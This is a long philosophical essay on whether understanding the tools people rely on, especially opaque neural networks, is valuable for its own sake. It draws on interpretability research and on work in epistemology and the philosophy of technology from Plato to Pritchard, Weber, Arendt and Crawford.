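# Is understanding the tools we rely on valuable in itself?

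## What it means to value understanding for itself

People rely on many tools even though few people, and sometimes nobody, can explain why they work. Philosophers have long asked whether understanding is worth having for its own sake or only for what it helps people do, and the question now also applies to artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose two AI systems predict from photographs which moles are cancerous, and they make the same predictions. The makers of one system can explain how it gets from a photograph to a prediction and what would happen if they changed part of the system. The makers of the other know only that its predictions hold up under testing. Does the unexplained system lack anything that matters?

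Some writers hold that people should understand the tools they rely on even where this improves no result. This is the principled case for understanding, while the practical case rests on safety, repairs and improvements. Most people will think first of safety, since a system that nobody understands might fail in a way that nobody foresees. If safety were the only reason to understand a system, understanding would be valuable only for what it prevents.

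### Why a neural network is opaque

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result. Pixel values, for example, go in and a prediction comes out. Programmers write a training procedure to set the weights rather than choosing them directly. The procedure compares the network's predictions with the correct answers for many examples and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the error. Beisbart and Räz (2022) write in *Philosophy of science at sea* that the creators of a traditional rule-based program fully determine its predictions, while the creators of a machine-learning system specify only how it learns to make them.

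Anyone who has a trained neural network's file can read every weight and repeat every multiplication. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) start from this fact in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and students understand those lines. After training, the researchers have a complete description of the network and its computations. Yet neither they nor anyone they know feels able to grasp how it works, and they cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing at the weights. They suggest that people best understand how such networks develop and learn.

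The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a computation opaque when it has too many relevant steps for a human to follow in reasonable time, and Beisbart and Räz point out that this holds for a deep network both in training and in use. Even someone who worked through every sum would have only a list of sums, because scientists cannot easily match the activity of the units to features that people recognise in the data, such as the ragged edge of a mole. Training alone does not make a system opaque, since a small decision tree, which is a branching series of simple tests, is also trained on data and people can read it.

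Interpretability is the research that tries to close this gap. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines it broadly as explaining what AI systems are doing in terms that a human can understand. Some methods explain only part of this. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to its classification, but doesn't show how the model used them. Mechanistic interpretability aims to explain how trained networks work by uncovering their underlying mechanisms, according to Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) proposes a modest standard of success, which is that researchers should at least be able to find a description more compressed than a list of all the weights and activity values. It concedes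 that a satisfying description may not exist for every trained network.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) observes that developers still generally train, evaluate, monitor and debug AI systems with techniques that do not depend on understanding how those systems work internally. The unexplained mole system is therefore the more typical of the two.

### Understanding and knowledge

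In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm gives the example of a person who knows that an eclipse occurred without understanding why. To understand something, here, is to grasp how or why it works, so that one can explain it and say what would happen if parts of it changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) illustrates this with car mechanics, who can make sense of engines they have never seen and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. A person who had merely memorised the manual would know many truths about the engine but could still be unable to do either.

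Even a short explanation draws on background knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* borrows a case from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard in which a man comes home to find his house burnt down, and the fire chief tells him that faulty wiring was the cause. He understands why the house burnt because he already knows something about sparks, overheating and fire. A small child could repeat what the chief said, and be right, with almost no understanding of why the house burnt.

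Understanding also comes in degrees, and feeling that one understands something is a poor guide to whether one does. People often think they know how a helicopter achieves lift when they are wrong. When the makers of the explained mole system claim to understand it, they have to support the claim by passing tests of what they can predict and explain.

Not everyone accepts that understanding is distinct from knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Paulina Sliwa the view that understanding something better is just knowing more of the related facts. If so, understanding has no value beyond that of the knowledge. The question about tools would remain much the same, because we could still ask whether knowing more about a tool is worthwhile when nothing practical depends on it.

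### Practical, final and intrinsic value

Cash is good only for what it buys, so its value is practical, or what philosophers call "instrumental". Health lets people do other worthwhile things, but they also care about being healthy for its own sake, and this second kind of value is final value. Because health has both kinds, showing that something is useful doesn't show that it is merely useful. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) includes understanding "as an end in itself" among the reasons why people should understand AI-built systems, and adds that this kind of value can accompany any practical benefit.

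Final value is easy to confuse with intrinsic value. In the strict sense, which goes back to the philosopher G. E. Moore, a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its internal properties. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, argue that some things have final value without having intrinsic value. Their best-known example is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. An exact replica would share all its internal properties, but admirers would still prize the original more. That extra value depends on the dress's relation to Diana, so it is not intrinsic, yet the admirers prize the dress for its own sake and not as a means to something else.

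One objection is that the dress is a means after all, because it connects its owner to Diana. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen grant that the wish for a connection may explain how the attitude arose, but deny that this makes the attitude instrumental. They compare the dress to a wilderness that people value because no human has touched it, and would still value even if they could never visit. Michael Zimmerman raises a harder worry by asking why a stamp's rarity should give it value for its own sake when its usefulness for sending letters does not. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen call this a fair worry and leave it to other theories to settle. So the dress shows, at most, that final value could depend on relations, and a separate argument is needed to show that understanding has such value.

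The distinction between intrinsic and final value matters for tools because writers on AI often say "intrinsic value" when they mean final value. The strict notion of intrinsic value suits the topic badly, since understanding a tool may well be worth having for itself because of the tool's relations to people, such as their dependence on it or its use in making decisions about them. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen also discuss an even closer example, from Christine Korsgaard, of a gorgeously enamelled frying pan that people may choose partly for its own sake, but only if it is useful. Someone could likewise hold that understanding a diagnostic system has final value only while doctors use the system, and that position is coherent and principled. Adeel (2018), in *A Virtue—Theoretic Approach to the Concept of a University*, reads the philosophers Pritchard and Jonathan Kvanvig as claiming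 that understanding has final value in this relational sense, without claiming that this value is strictly intrinsic.

### The equal-performance comparison

The two mole systems are an example of a general test. We imagine two tools that give the same results, only one of which we understand, and ask whether anything is missing in the case of the other. If something is, understanding has a value that does not come from the results.

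The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* recounts a similar comparison from Plato's *Meno*. A traveller who merely has a true belief about the road to Larissa will get there just as well as one who knows the way. Plato answers that knowledge is still better because it is "tied down". The traveller who knows the way will keep going when the road seems to bend in the wrong direction, while the other may lose confidence and turn back. But this is a practical advantage, and it contradicts the assumption that both travellers would arrive equally well.

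The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Suppose someone prefers the understood mole system because its makers would notice if its predictions depended on the lighting in one clinic's photographs. That failure may never happen, but protection against it is still a practical benefit, just as insurance is useful to people who never make a claim. To test whether someone values understanding for itself, we therefore need to compare two systems that have performed equally well so far, will do equally well on new patients and in new hospitals, and are equally easy to repair and improve.

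Testing whether we value understanding for itself requires holding many other benefits equal. Beisbart and Räz report a list of these from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. Interpretability can increase trust in a model, help researchers infer causes in the world, show whether the model will transfer to other uses, provide further information about a decision, and support fair and ethical decisions. Comfort must also be held equal, since a doctor who wants an explanation only for peace of mind values it as a means to that end.

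Holding all of this equal removes the practical value of understanding by stipulation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the parallel example of Sylvia, who has a medical check-up every year and then becomes invulnerable to any illness a doctor could diagnose. Her check-ups lose their medical value because they no longer help keep her well. Similarly, an explanation of a system that is certain never to fail has no value unless it has some value other than practical value.

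The philosopher Maya Krishnan has argued that the goals behind interpretability can be stated without mentioning interpretability, and that researchers should pursue those goals directly. Beisbart and Räz think this is too quick, because interpretability may be valuable in itself, and it may also be an all-purpose means, as money is in daily life. Only the first reason would hold up in the equal-performance comparison, since money is about the clearest example of something with only practical value.

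One weakness of the test is that nobody is ever in the position it describes. Real tools come with no guarantee about the future, and people who have seen unexplained machines break down may still prefer the understood system out of habit, even when the thought experiment stipulates identical results. Simply preferring that system is therefore weak evidence that understanding has final value. The comparison is more useful for sorting arguments for understanding a tool, by asking whether each still works when every result is the same.

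### Who should understand what, and how deeply

"We should understand our tools" can mean several things, and an argument for one of them may do nothing for the others.

It matters who is supposed to understand a tool. For the mole system, it might be the doctor who uses it, the engineers who built it, the patient, or just anyone. Beisbart and Räz describe an account by Carlos Zednik in which the maker of a system typically asks how it turns inputs into outputs, while a person affected by a decision is more likely to ask why. One group also can't easily pass its understanding to another. If I tell you that the next train arrives at 4:15, you know it too, but a teacher who explains how diabetes works can't be sure the class will understand. If the principled case requires every user to understand every tool, almost everyone constantly falls short. If it requires only that someone understands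 each tool, most familiar machines meet the requirement, but many neural networks do not.

Understanding can also have different objects. One can try to understand the tool as a whole, a single output (why did it flag this mole?), or the subject people apply the tool to, here skin cancer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a driver who looks at a fuel gauge to learn about the fuel and seldom thinks about the gauge itself. This distinction is a problem for the argument that AI models deserve to be understood for their own sake because science aims at understanding for its own sake. Beisbart and Räz reply that scientists try to understand phenomena they find worth studying, not just any phenomenon. Tumours are worth studying, but it doesn't follow that the software is too.

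Understanding the software would be a means to something valuable in itself if we needed it to understand tumours, but whether we do is disputed. In a case study of a network trained to identify melanoma, Emily Sullivan argues that our understanding of the disease is limited mainly by a lack of evidence connecting the model to the disease, and much less by ignorance of the model's inner workings. If she is right, doctors could learn a good deal about melanoma from a network whose workings they don't understand.

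Someone who wants to understand a tool for practical reasons can go as deep as the use demands and stop when more detail would change no decision. Some uses demand more than others, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that judging the safety of critical AI systems may take more faithful explanations than other uses do. Someone who values understanding for itself needs another way to decide when an explanation is deep enough. There is also an upper limit on depth. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has pointed out that a completely correct explanation of a complicated model would duplicate the model, so any explanation that people can use must leave something out or get something slightly wrong. Such an explanation can still help, as the ideal gas law helps physicists understand real gases even though no real gas obeys it exactly.

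If understanding a tool has final value, people have a reason to seek it, but not necessarily a duty to obtain it whatever the sacrifice. Philosophers call such value *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts in favour of something but can be outweighed by other considerations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes the example of a man who has a dislocated shoulder repaired in hospital but catches meningitis in the waiting room. The repair was good even though the visit as a whole was a disaster. Similarly, a hospital could be right to choose an opaque system over an intelligible one if the opaque system caught more cancers, even though the hospital would be giving up something of value.

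## The philosophical argument that understanding has value of its own

The best-known argument that understanding is worth having for its own sake grew out of a puzzle in Plato's *Meno* about why knowledge is better than a correct guess even when it is no more useful, as when either would get a traveller to Larissa. Plato answers that knowledge is tied down, like the mythical statues of Daedalus, which were so lifelike that people tethered them to stop them running away (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). But being tied down only makes knowledge more useful to the traveller, so this answer doesn't solve the puzzle.

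### From knowledge to understanding

Reliabilists say that knowledge is true belief from a source that is usually right, such as good eyesight or an accurate map. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski objects that the source seems to add no value once the belief is true. A good cup of espresso is no better for having come from a reliable machine than from a faulty one that happened to work. DePaul and Grimm (2007), in *Review Essay on Jonathan Kvanvig's The Value of Knowledge*, give the example of a game-winning home run, which is worth the same whether a famous power hitter or a weak batter hit it. We want reliable sources because they tend to produce good coffee or true beliefs, so once we have the coffee or the belief, the source's reliability adds no further value. Philosophers call this the swamping problem because the value of the truth swamps the value of the reliable source.

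The same holds for a single prediction by a diagnostic system. Once the system has correctly classified a mole as harmless, its reliability does not make that prediction any better, although it matters a great deal to anyone who will need the system again.

Berit Brogaard has replied that a thing's source can make it more valuable without changing the thing itself, as when a dress is more valuable because it was Princess Diana's. A true belief might likewise be more valuable because it came from an ability that is valuable in its own right. But this reply requires the ability to have some value besides its reliability, and several philosophers have looked for such a value.

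Jonathan Kvanvig concluded in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003) that knowledge has no special value of its own. He accepts that good reasons or intellectual virtue can make a belief better, but a true belief with good reasons can still fall short of knowledge. Suppose someone sees what looks like a barn and concludes that there is a barn in the field. The object is a fake, but a real barn is hidden behind it. The belief is true and reasonable, but the person was lucky and didn't know. Philosophers have spent decades adding conditions to the definition of knowledge to exclude this kind of luck. Kvanvig thinks these conditions are so ad hoc that nobody has reason to care whether a belief meets them, so a belief can have everything that makes knowledge valuable without being knowledge.

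Kvanvig holds that understanding is a grasp of how one's beliefs fit together, and that a person can have it even if those beliefs are true by luck. Perrine (2020), in *On Some Arguments for Epistemic Value Pluralism*, discusses his example of a reader who happens to pick up a book about the Comanche's dominance of the southern plains of North America from the late seventeenth to the late nineteenth century. The book's author was guessing, but the guesses were all true. The reader doesn't know what the book tells her, because it is true only by chance. Kvanvig says she still understands the Comanche's dominance if she sees how the facts fit together. He concludes that understanding consists of truth and a grasp of connections, and he holds that both are worth having.

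Critics have attacked most parts of this account. Brogaard objects that it compares understanding a whole subject with knowing a single fact, even though knowing a whole subject also requires beliefs that fit together. DePaul and Grimm doubt that anyone ever thought every component of knowledge was valuable. If we pick a person and a proposition at random, there is probably nothing good about that person believing the proposition.

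Perrine's own objection matters most to whether understanding is valuable for its own sake. Kvanvig values the grasp of connections because it gives people grounds, by their own standards, for thinking their beliefs true. He thinks following one's own standards is worthwhile as an attempt to reach the truth, even when the attempt is hopeless, just as it is worth taking a half-court basketball shot for a million dollars. Perrine points out that this makes the grasp valuable for the sake of truth. So even if understanding contains something more than true belief, as Kvanvig claims, he hasn't shown that people should want the extra part for its own sake.

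### Pritchard's argument from achievement

Duncan Pritchard agrees with Kvanvig that the special value belongs to understanding, as Pritchard (2008), in *Knowing the answer, understanding and epistemic value*, argues, but he traces it to the value of achievement. The argument has three premises:

1. An achievement is a success that someone reaches because of their own ability.
2. Achievements have final value.
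3. Understanding why something is so is always an achievement.

It follows that understanding why something is so has final value.

Pritchard supports the second premise with a version of the equal-performance comparison, which *Epistemic Value and Achievement* (Whiting, 2012) quotes. You are pursuing a goal and can either merely succeed or succeed in a way that counts as an achievement, and neither option has a practical advantage over the other. Pritchard expects you to choose the achievement and thinks you would be right. Someone doing a crossword, for example, would rather work out the answers than get them by lucky guesses.

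The definition in the first premise is too broad. Picking up a mug of tea is a success due to ability, but hardly an achievement. Pritchard therefore adds that the person must either overcome a significant obstacle or exercise a significant level of ability. Some achievements are still pointless or wicked, such as counting the blades of grass on a lawn or committing genocide. He replies that these are valuable only as achievements, and that their other features can reduce their overall value to nothing or make it negative. Many people will object to giving a murderer's skill any credit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a weaker position, that achievements are by nature valuable although some of them are not. Anyone who accepts this position can no longer infer that every case of understanding has final value.

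Pritchard excludes knowledge from the argument because people can acquire it with little effort of their own. A visitor to Chicago who asks a passer-by for directions to the Sears Tower comes to know where it is, but most of the credit belongs to the passer-by. Understanding seems to require more of a person's own effort. A small child who repeats a fire chief's explanation of a fire may know its cause, but has neither understood it nor achieved anything.

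Luck also seems to affect understanding and achievement in the same way. An archer who hits a target deserves credit even if, unknown to her, force fields protected every other target on the range. Similarly, a man might ask a real fire officer why his house burnt down when everyone else nearby in uniform is an impostor who would have given him a false answer. Pritchard thinks the man understands why the house burnt down but does not know why, because he could easily have asked an impostor.

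Whiting replies that these parallels show only that understanding resembles achievement. The child lacks understanding because he has no idea how wiring could start a fire. If he had somehow picked up the right background beliefs, he might have understood the explanation without using any skill.

### Understanding that comes too easily

The third premise has drawn the most criticism. Carter and Gordon, in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, describe Lauren, who works out why M-theory, a theory in physics, requires eleven dimensions when string theories require ten. She also works out that her tumble-dryer has stopped because it is unplugged. She comes to understand both, but only the physics takes unusual ability or effort.

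Pritchard argues that when understanding comes easily, the ease can be a sign of great skill. An expert may see at a glance what new data mean, just as a champion golfer plays a difficult shot without strain. Carter and Gordon answer that this explanation works only if the task would be hard for an average person. Some golf shots are easy for everyone, and so is noticing that a dryer is unplugged.

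Whiting gives even simpler cases. He understands why his lettuces are failing when he sees slugs on them, and why there is milk on the floor when he sees his son knock over a glass. If Pritchard counts these as exercises of significant ability, then picking up a mug of tea should probably count too, and the stricter definition of achievement has lost its point. If he doesn't count them, people often understand things without achieving anything. One could deny that Lauren really understands why the dryer stopped, but then people would understand far less about their everyday lives than they usually think.

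Understanding can also come from someone else, although it is harder to pass on than a simple fact like a train time. When a fire chief explains to an adult that faulty wiring started a fire, the adult may understand at once. Grimm (2011) argues in *The Value of Understanding* that the chief deserves most of the credit because he investigated the scene. If he had wrongly blamed a stray cigarette, the listener would have accepted that explanation just as readily.

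Grimm still finds something right in Pritchard's idea. The chief deserves credit for the truth of the explanation, but the listener seems to deserve credit for grasping it, since nobody else can do that for him. Even then, a patient teacher may deserve most of the credit, as Socrates does when he leads a slave boy through a geometrical proof in the *Meno*. And if simply grasping something counts as an achievement, people achieve things of this kind all day long, and it is hard to see what is special about understanding.

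Carter and Gordon conclude that final value belongs to a rich understanding of a whole subject, such as a type of cancer or a period of history, and not to the kind of understanding Pritchard attached it to. Someone with a rich understanding grasps many connected facts, can say what would happen if some of them were different, and quickly sees where new information fits. Carter and Gordon compare a novice fire officer, who spots faulty wiring because his course covered it in the first few days, with a scientist who has studied the wiring and the chemistry of the fire. Both understand why the house burnt down, but only the scientist's understanding seems to have much value of its own, and the philosophers attribute this to his understanding of the wider subject.

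This account handles the easy cases much better than Pritchard's, but the support for it is weaker because it consists of evidence about what people like and admire. Carter and Gordon observe that people enjoy understanding broad subjects, admire those who understand many of them, and prefer such understanding to a collection of separate facts.

### Whether achievement is the right kind of value

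Whiting argues that even if all understanding involved achievement, that would explain only the value of coming to understand something, not the value of understanding it. Climbing Mount Everest is a great achievement, but it doesn't follow that sitting on the summit is one, even if climbing was the only way to get there. He admits that this argument is not decisive. It does matter for tools, because an engineer who spent years working out how a machine operates and a colleague who learnt it from her in an afternoon may now understand it equally well, but if the value lies in working it out, the colleague has missed most of it.

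*The Intrinsic Value of Scientific Knowledge and Understanding* raises a different objection to Pritchard. It argues that achievement adds no *epistemic* value (value from the point of view of inquiry) beyond that of the true beliefs that come with understanding. People also achieve things in archery and mountaineering, so whatever makes achievement good is not specific to the intellect.

Even if understanding has final value because it is an achievement, that is a poor reason to prefer a tool that people understand to one they don't, because building the opaque tool may also have been an achievement. A team that trains a network to recognise cancers better than any doctor has overcome a significant obstacle, even if nobody on the team can explain how the network does it. This may not matter to someone who asks only whether understanding has final value, since understanding can have that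 value even if other achievements have it too.

### Transparency, mirroring and truth

Grimm's survey covers two other possible sources of the value of understanding. One is transparency. Zagzebski holds that a person can know something without knowing that they know it, but cannot understand something without being aware of understanding it. Understanding would then give a kind of security that knowledge lacks. The history of medicine counts against this view, since doctors once felt sure they saw how black bile caused melancholy, though no such connection existed. Grimm suggests that people can at least tell whether they have a picture of the world that makes sense to them, and he thinks it is not unreasonable to want such a picture for its own sake. But a believer in astrology has one too. People want an inquiry to help them make sense of the world as it is, and they can't tell from a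 feeling of insight whether they have done so.

The other source is what Grimm calls mirroring. A student who accepts on her teacher's word that force equals mass times acceleration has a true belief, but one who grasps how changing one of the three quantities would change the others also has a mind that reflects the structure of the law. Grimm illustrates the difference with Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise, in which the Tortoise accepts every premise of an argument, and even accepts that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, but never sees that the conclusion follows.

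Mirroring is, to my mind, an awkward thing to measure, but as an explanation it has clear advantages over achievement. → 

The view that understanding is valuable because it reflects the world more deeply covers even understanding that came easily or from a teacher, since it concerns what it is like to have understanding, however one got it. It also explains why understanding something is better than knowing the corresponding bare fact, without implying that all understanding is worth more than any knowledge. For example, seeing why a feather fell one way rather than another need not be worth more than knowing whether God exists. But the view assumes that a deeper reflection of the world is better in itself. Grimm concedes that there is more reason to doubt this than to doubt that people value understanding because it helps them predict and control things.

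Some philosophers hold that truth is the only basic good in inquiry and that every other good in inquiry gets its value from truth. Michael DePaul objects by comparing two sets with the same number of true beliefs. One contains a well-established scientific theory and the evidence for it, and the other contains simple sums and passing sensations. The first set seems better, so he concludes that something besides truth must matter. Perrine replies that some truths may be worth more than others, either because people are interested in them or because they describe more fundamental features of the world. He still rejects the truth-only view, but for a reason unrelated to understanding. He argues that it is good in itself to value things that are good in themselves.

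Pritchard himself now defends the primacy of truth. In *Understanding and veritism* (2024), he argues that this view fits well with the idea that inquiry aims at understanding. If an expert gives you the right answer but it makes no sense to you, you should keep inquiring, and he thinks you would do so because you care about the truth. This need not contradict his argument from achievement, since he distinguishes between value from the point of view of inquiry and the value that understanding may have in a good life. Understanding could even have final value on the truth-only view, provided that truth explained that value.

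### Wanting to understand

All of these arguments rely on what people would prefer, and psychologists have shown that people will give something up for information they can't use. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2009), in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning*, let people spend scarce tokens or waiting time to see the answers to trivia questions. People spent more when they were more curious. Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, found that people would pay to learn the outcome of a lottery early, even though this could not affect what they won.

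Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020), in *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger at the risk of electric shocks*, showed people magic tricks and offered them a gamble. Winning meant a chance to learn the secret of the trick, and losing meant an electric shock. The more curious people were about a trick, the more willing they were to gamble. Curiosity about a magic trick is closer to a desire for understanding than curiosity about a lottery result, because the secret explains how the trick works.

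Such experiments show that people value information, and perhaps explanations, even when it brings them no further reward, but they don't show that people are right to do so. Bergström (1994) argues in *Notes on the Value of Science* that people's wanting knowledge for its own sake doesn't show that it is good in itself. Some people want money, fame or power for its own sake, and we don't conclude that these are good in themselves. We can also explain why people want knowledge without assuming that it is good. Curiosity may have helped our ancestors survive, or people may have sought knowledge as a means so often that they came to want it for itself.

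Bergström also doubts that the desire for knowledge is as general as scholars suppose. A scientist typically wants to be the one who discovers the answer, and nearly everyone is indifferent to nearly all knowledge, such as the latest findings on Shakespeare's adverbs. The people who call knowledge good in itself are mostly scientists and intellectuals, who benefit when others believe it.

Bergström's most direct argument concerns Ivan, who will die within weeks and can do nothing but watch television. One channel shows good films, which he prefers. The other shows educational programmes, which would give him somewhat less pleasure but much more knowledge. Bergström argues that if knowledge were good in itself, Ivan ought to watch the educational programmes and his wife ought to persuade him to, which Bergström considers absurd. But these obligations follow only if the extra knowledge is worth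 more than the lost pleasure. Someone who thinks knowledge has a little value of its own can agree that Ivan should enjoy his films, so the example mainly counts against the view that this value is large.

*The Intrinsic Value of Scientific Knowledge and Understanding*, a published reply to Bergström, argues that true belief, and in turn knowledge, is intrinsically valuable because people value true beliefs for their own sake, and because this valuing helps to explain the scientific worldview as a whole. The weak point is the inference from the fact that people value truth to the conclusion that truth is valuable. Bergström could accept that a love of truth explains a good deal about science and still deny that it shows truth to be good in itself.

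### How much the value could weigh

Trivial subjects are the hardest case for the claim that understanding is always valuable. In *Truth is not (very) Intrinsically Valuable*, Wrenn examines the parallel claim about truth. There is a truth about whether the number of blades of grass in his garden is prime, but nobody wants to know it. Kvanvig explains this lack of interest by saying that people have limited time and more pressing concerns. A being without those limits would be better off knowing everything, Kvanvig argues, so even this truth must have some value.

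Wrenn grants that the thought has some appeal, but points out that it establishes little. A value that matters only when nothing else is at stake is "the merest quantum of value", and it doesn't show what anyone should give up for it. He suspects that truth has no value of its own. Understanding might still have more value than truth alone, as DePaul's comparison suggests. But anyone who derives the whole value of understanding from truth has to explain how truth could give understanding much value when it has so little itself.

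This makes some tools much better candidates than others for understanding that is valuable in itself. Lauren gains little or nothing of lasting value by seeing that her dryer is unplugged. A jet engine or a large neural network is a better candidate because understanding it would mean grasping many connected parts and being able to say how changes in some would affect the rest. If two such machines always performed equally well but engineers understood only one of them, their understanding would still be worth having. A passenger or patient who had only heard that the engineers understood the machine would not have that benefit.

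None of these philosophers offers a way to weigh the value of understanding against accuracy, money or time. *The Intrinsic Value of Scientific Knowledge and Understanding* draws the boldest conclusion, that there are obligations to acquire scientific knowledge and understanding, but these are only *prima facie* obligations, which more important considerations can override. A hospital could not use this literature to decide how many missed cancers to accept in exchange for an intelligible system, and would find no reason in it to accept any.

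## Using everyday machines that other people understand

Nearly everyone relies on machines they couldn't explain, and few people see this as a loss. In *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture to students in Munich, Max Weber (1919) gives the example of a tram passenger who, unless he is a physicist, has no idea how the tram gets moving. Weber adds that the passenger doesn't need to know. He can count on the tram to behave as it usually does, and he plans his day accordingly. Weber also bets that nearly all the economists in the hall would give different answers if asked why money sometimes buys more and sometimes less, although they all spend it without difficulty.

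Weber thinks that people in societies without modern technology know far more about their own tools than a tram passenger knows about trams. Scientific progress has therefore taught individuals, or at least led them to believe, that they could learn how the things around them work whenever they wished, but it has not given them more knowledge of those things. They no longer need magic to deal with mysterious forces, because they think people can in principle master everything by calculation. Weber calls this change the disenchantment of the world.

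### Being able to find out

Weber's passenger can count on the tram, and he could also find out how it works. Weber was describing modern life rather than saying when people may rely on a machine, and his remark that the passenger does not need to know depends only on the tram behaving regularly. But anyone who uses the example to defend ignorance of machines in general has to ask how much that defence depends on the passenger being able to find out.

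Understanding how a machine works is valuable partly for practical reasons. If people can find out how a tram works, they can mend it and notice when its brakes are wearing thin. They can also judge whether it is safe to run through floodwater if it has never done so before, when its past record would be a poor guide.

Being able to find out how the tram works also affects the passenger's position even if nothing ever goes wrong. He doesn't know how electric motors work because he prefers to spend his time on other things, but he could decide to learn tomorrow. Passengers on a second tram that nobody can explain would not have that choice. If lacking it is a loss, the loss isn't practical, provided the second tram always runs as well as the first.

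Weber's account suggests that these passengers are a little like people who depend on the goodwill of a spirit. People had reason to worry about spirits because spirits were capricious, but a spirit that was always reliable would get the passengers to work as well as a motor does. If depending on it would still be regrettable, that must be because people want the world they live in to make sense to them. Weber doesn't claim to show that they are right to want this. He says that natural scientists with a true vocation presuppose that the laws of nature are worth knowing for their own sake, and that nobody can prove this presupposition.

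"Could find out" is also vague. The passenger might lack the talent or the years of study needed to understand a full explanation, and the manufacturer might keep the design secret. It is reasonable to require only that an explanation exists and that a curious passenger could get at least a rough version of it. Trams, zips and refrigerators all meet this standard.

Unlike Weber's tram passenger, someone who uses a large neural network could not at present learn how it works, even if they wished to. The two share only the ability to count on the machine. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has called this kind of ignorance unprecedented in the history of technology. No mysterious force is involved, so in one sense the network is as disenchanted as the tram. But Weber treats learning how something works and mastering it by calculation as much the same thing, and people can do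 all of a network's calculations without understanding it.

### The case for not understanding

Some philosophers think people should be glad to leave most understanding to others. In *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911), Alfred North Whitehead attacks the familiar advice that we should always think about what we are doing. He argues that civilisation advances as people become able to perform a greater number of important operations without thinking about them. His subject is mathematical notation, where good symbols let people do by habit what would otherwise take hard reasoning. Whitehead compares acts of thought to cavalry charges, which a commander has to save for the decisive moments because they need fresh horses.

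Whitehead's argument is practical. Attention is scarce, and a passenger who is thinking about the motor can't also think about her work. Someone can accept this and still value understanding for its own sake, just as someone who loves music may keep it off while working. The argument also works best when people can stop and think if they need to. A student who gets an absurd answer from an algebraic rule can go back over the reasoning, or ask a teacher to. But when nobody understands a machine, a user who stops to think may have little to consider except whether to keep using it.

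In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig makes the stronger claim that relying on experts can be more rational than thinking for oneself. Lack of time is only part of his reason. If I investigate a medical question without training and trust my own conclusion over the specialists', I am more likely to be wrong than if I had deferred to them. Hardwig argues that when I have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, I have good reasons to believe it myself, even if I could not follow the expert's reasons.

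Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig discusses a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. He concludes that either a person can know something without having all the evidence for it, or the real knower in such cases is the group.

Hardwig defends deferring to experts because it leads to better-founded beliefs, so his reason too concerns results. On his view, a passenger should believe the engineer who says that the brakes are sound. It doesn't follow that believing the engineer is as good as understanding brakes, and Hardwig's argument doesn't require that it is. He also assumes that a person or group somewhere along the chain has the reasons for the belief. When a doctor accepts a prediction from an opaque system, nobody may know the reasons for it. The doctor can still point out, as a reliabilist would, that the system is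 usually right, but then she is relying on its record rather than on anyone's expertise.

### Estrangement, thoughtlessness and repair

In *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958), the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon argues that people are estranged from machines mainly because they do not know what machines are. Educated people recognise the meaning of a painting or a poem but treat a machine as merely useful. They also imagine robots with hostile intentions. Simondon thinks both attitudes come from the same ignorance. A machine is the product of human thought and effort, so someone who doesn't understand machines fails to recognise something human in them. He proposes making technical knowledge part of general culture.

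This has a practical side, since people who fear or worship machines are likely to use them badly. But Simondon's main complaint would apply even to a tram that always ran perfectly, so it is at least partly principled. However, if estrangement is an unpleasant feeling, most tram passengers don't have it, and if people can be estranged without noticing, Simondon needs to explain why that is bad for a contented passenger. His best reply would probably be that the passenger is missing something worth appreciating, as someone who never learnt to read misses literature. That gives people a reason to learn about some machines but leaves them free to choose which. This reason is weaker for a neural network, because a training procedure set the weights and there may be less human thought in them to recognise.

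Hannah Arendt's worry in the prologue to *The Human Condition* (1958) is mainly political. She observes that scientists can now express some truths in formulas, and prove them by building things, but cannot put them into ordinary speech. If know-how and thought have separated for good, she warns, people will be at the mercy of whatever gadgets are technically possible, however murderous. She wrote shortly after the launch of the first artificial satellite, in the age of nuclear weapons.

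Much of Arendt's argument is about safety, as her mention of murderous gadgets suggests. But she also cares about people being able to discuss what they are doing and decide whether to do it, and she would object to losing this ability even if the gadgets turned out to be harmless. That objection is one of principle, but it supports public discussion rather than knowledge of how machines work inside. Citizens can debate whether and where to build a tramline if they know what trams do to a street and who will pay for them, and few of them need to know about the motor. It matters more to Arendt's argument that somebody can put the workings into words when a decision depends on them.

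In *Shop Class as Soulcraft* (2009), Matthew Crawford, a motorcycle mechanic with a doctorate in political philosophy, defends the value of personally understanding the machines we own. He describes how manufacturers have made it harder for owners to look after their own things. Some cars, for instance, no longer have a dipstick for checking the oil, so the owner waits for a warning message. Crawford thinks that people who can take apart and repair what they own are more self-reliant. He also thinks the work demands real attention to how things are, since a badly repaired engine won't start even if the mechanic is happy with the repair.

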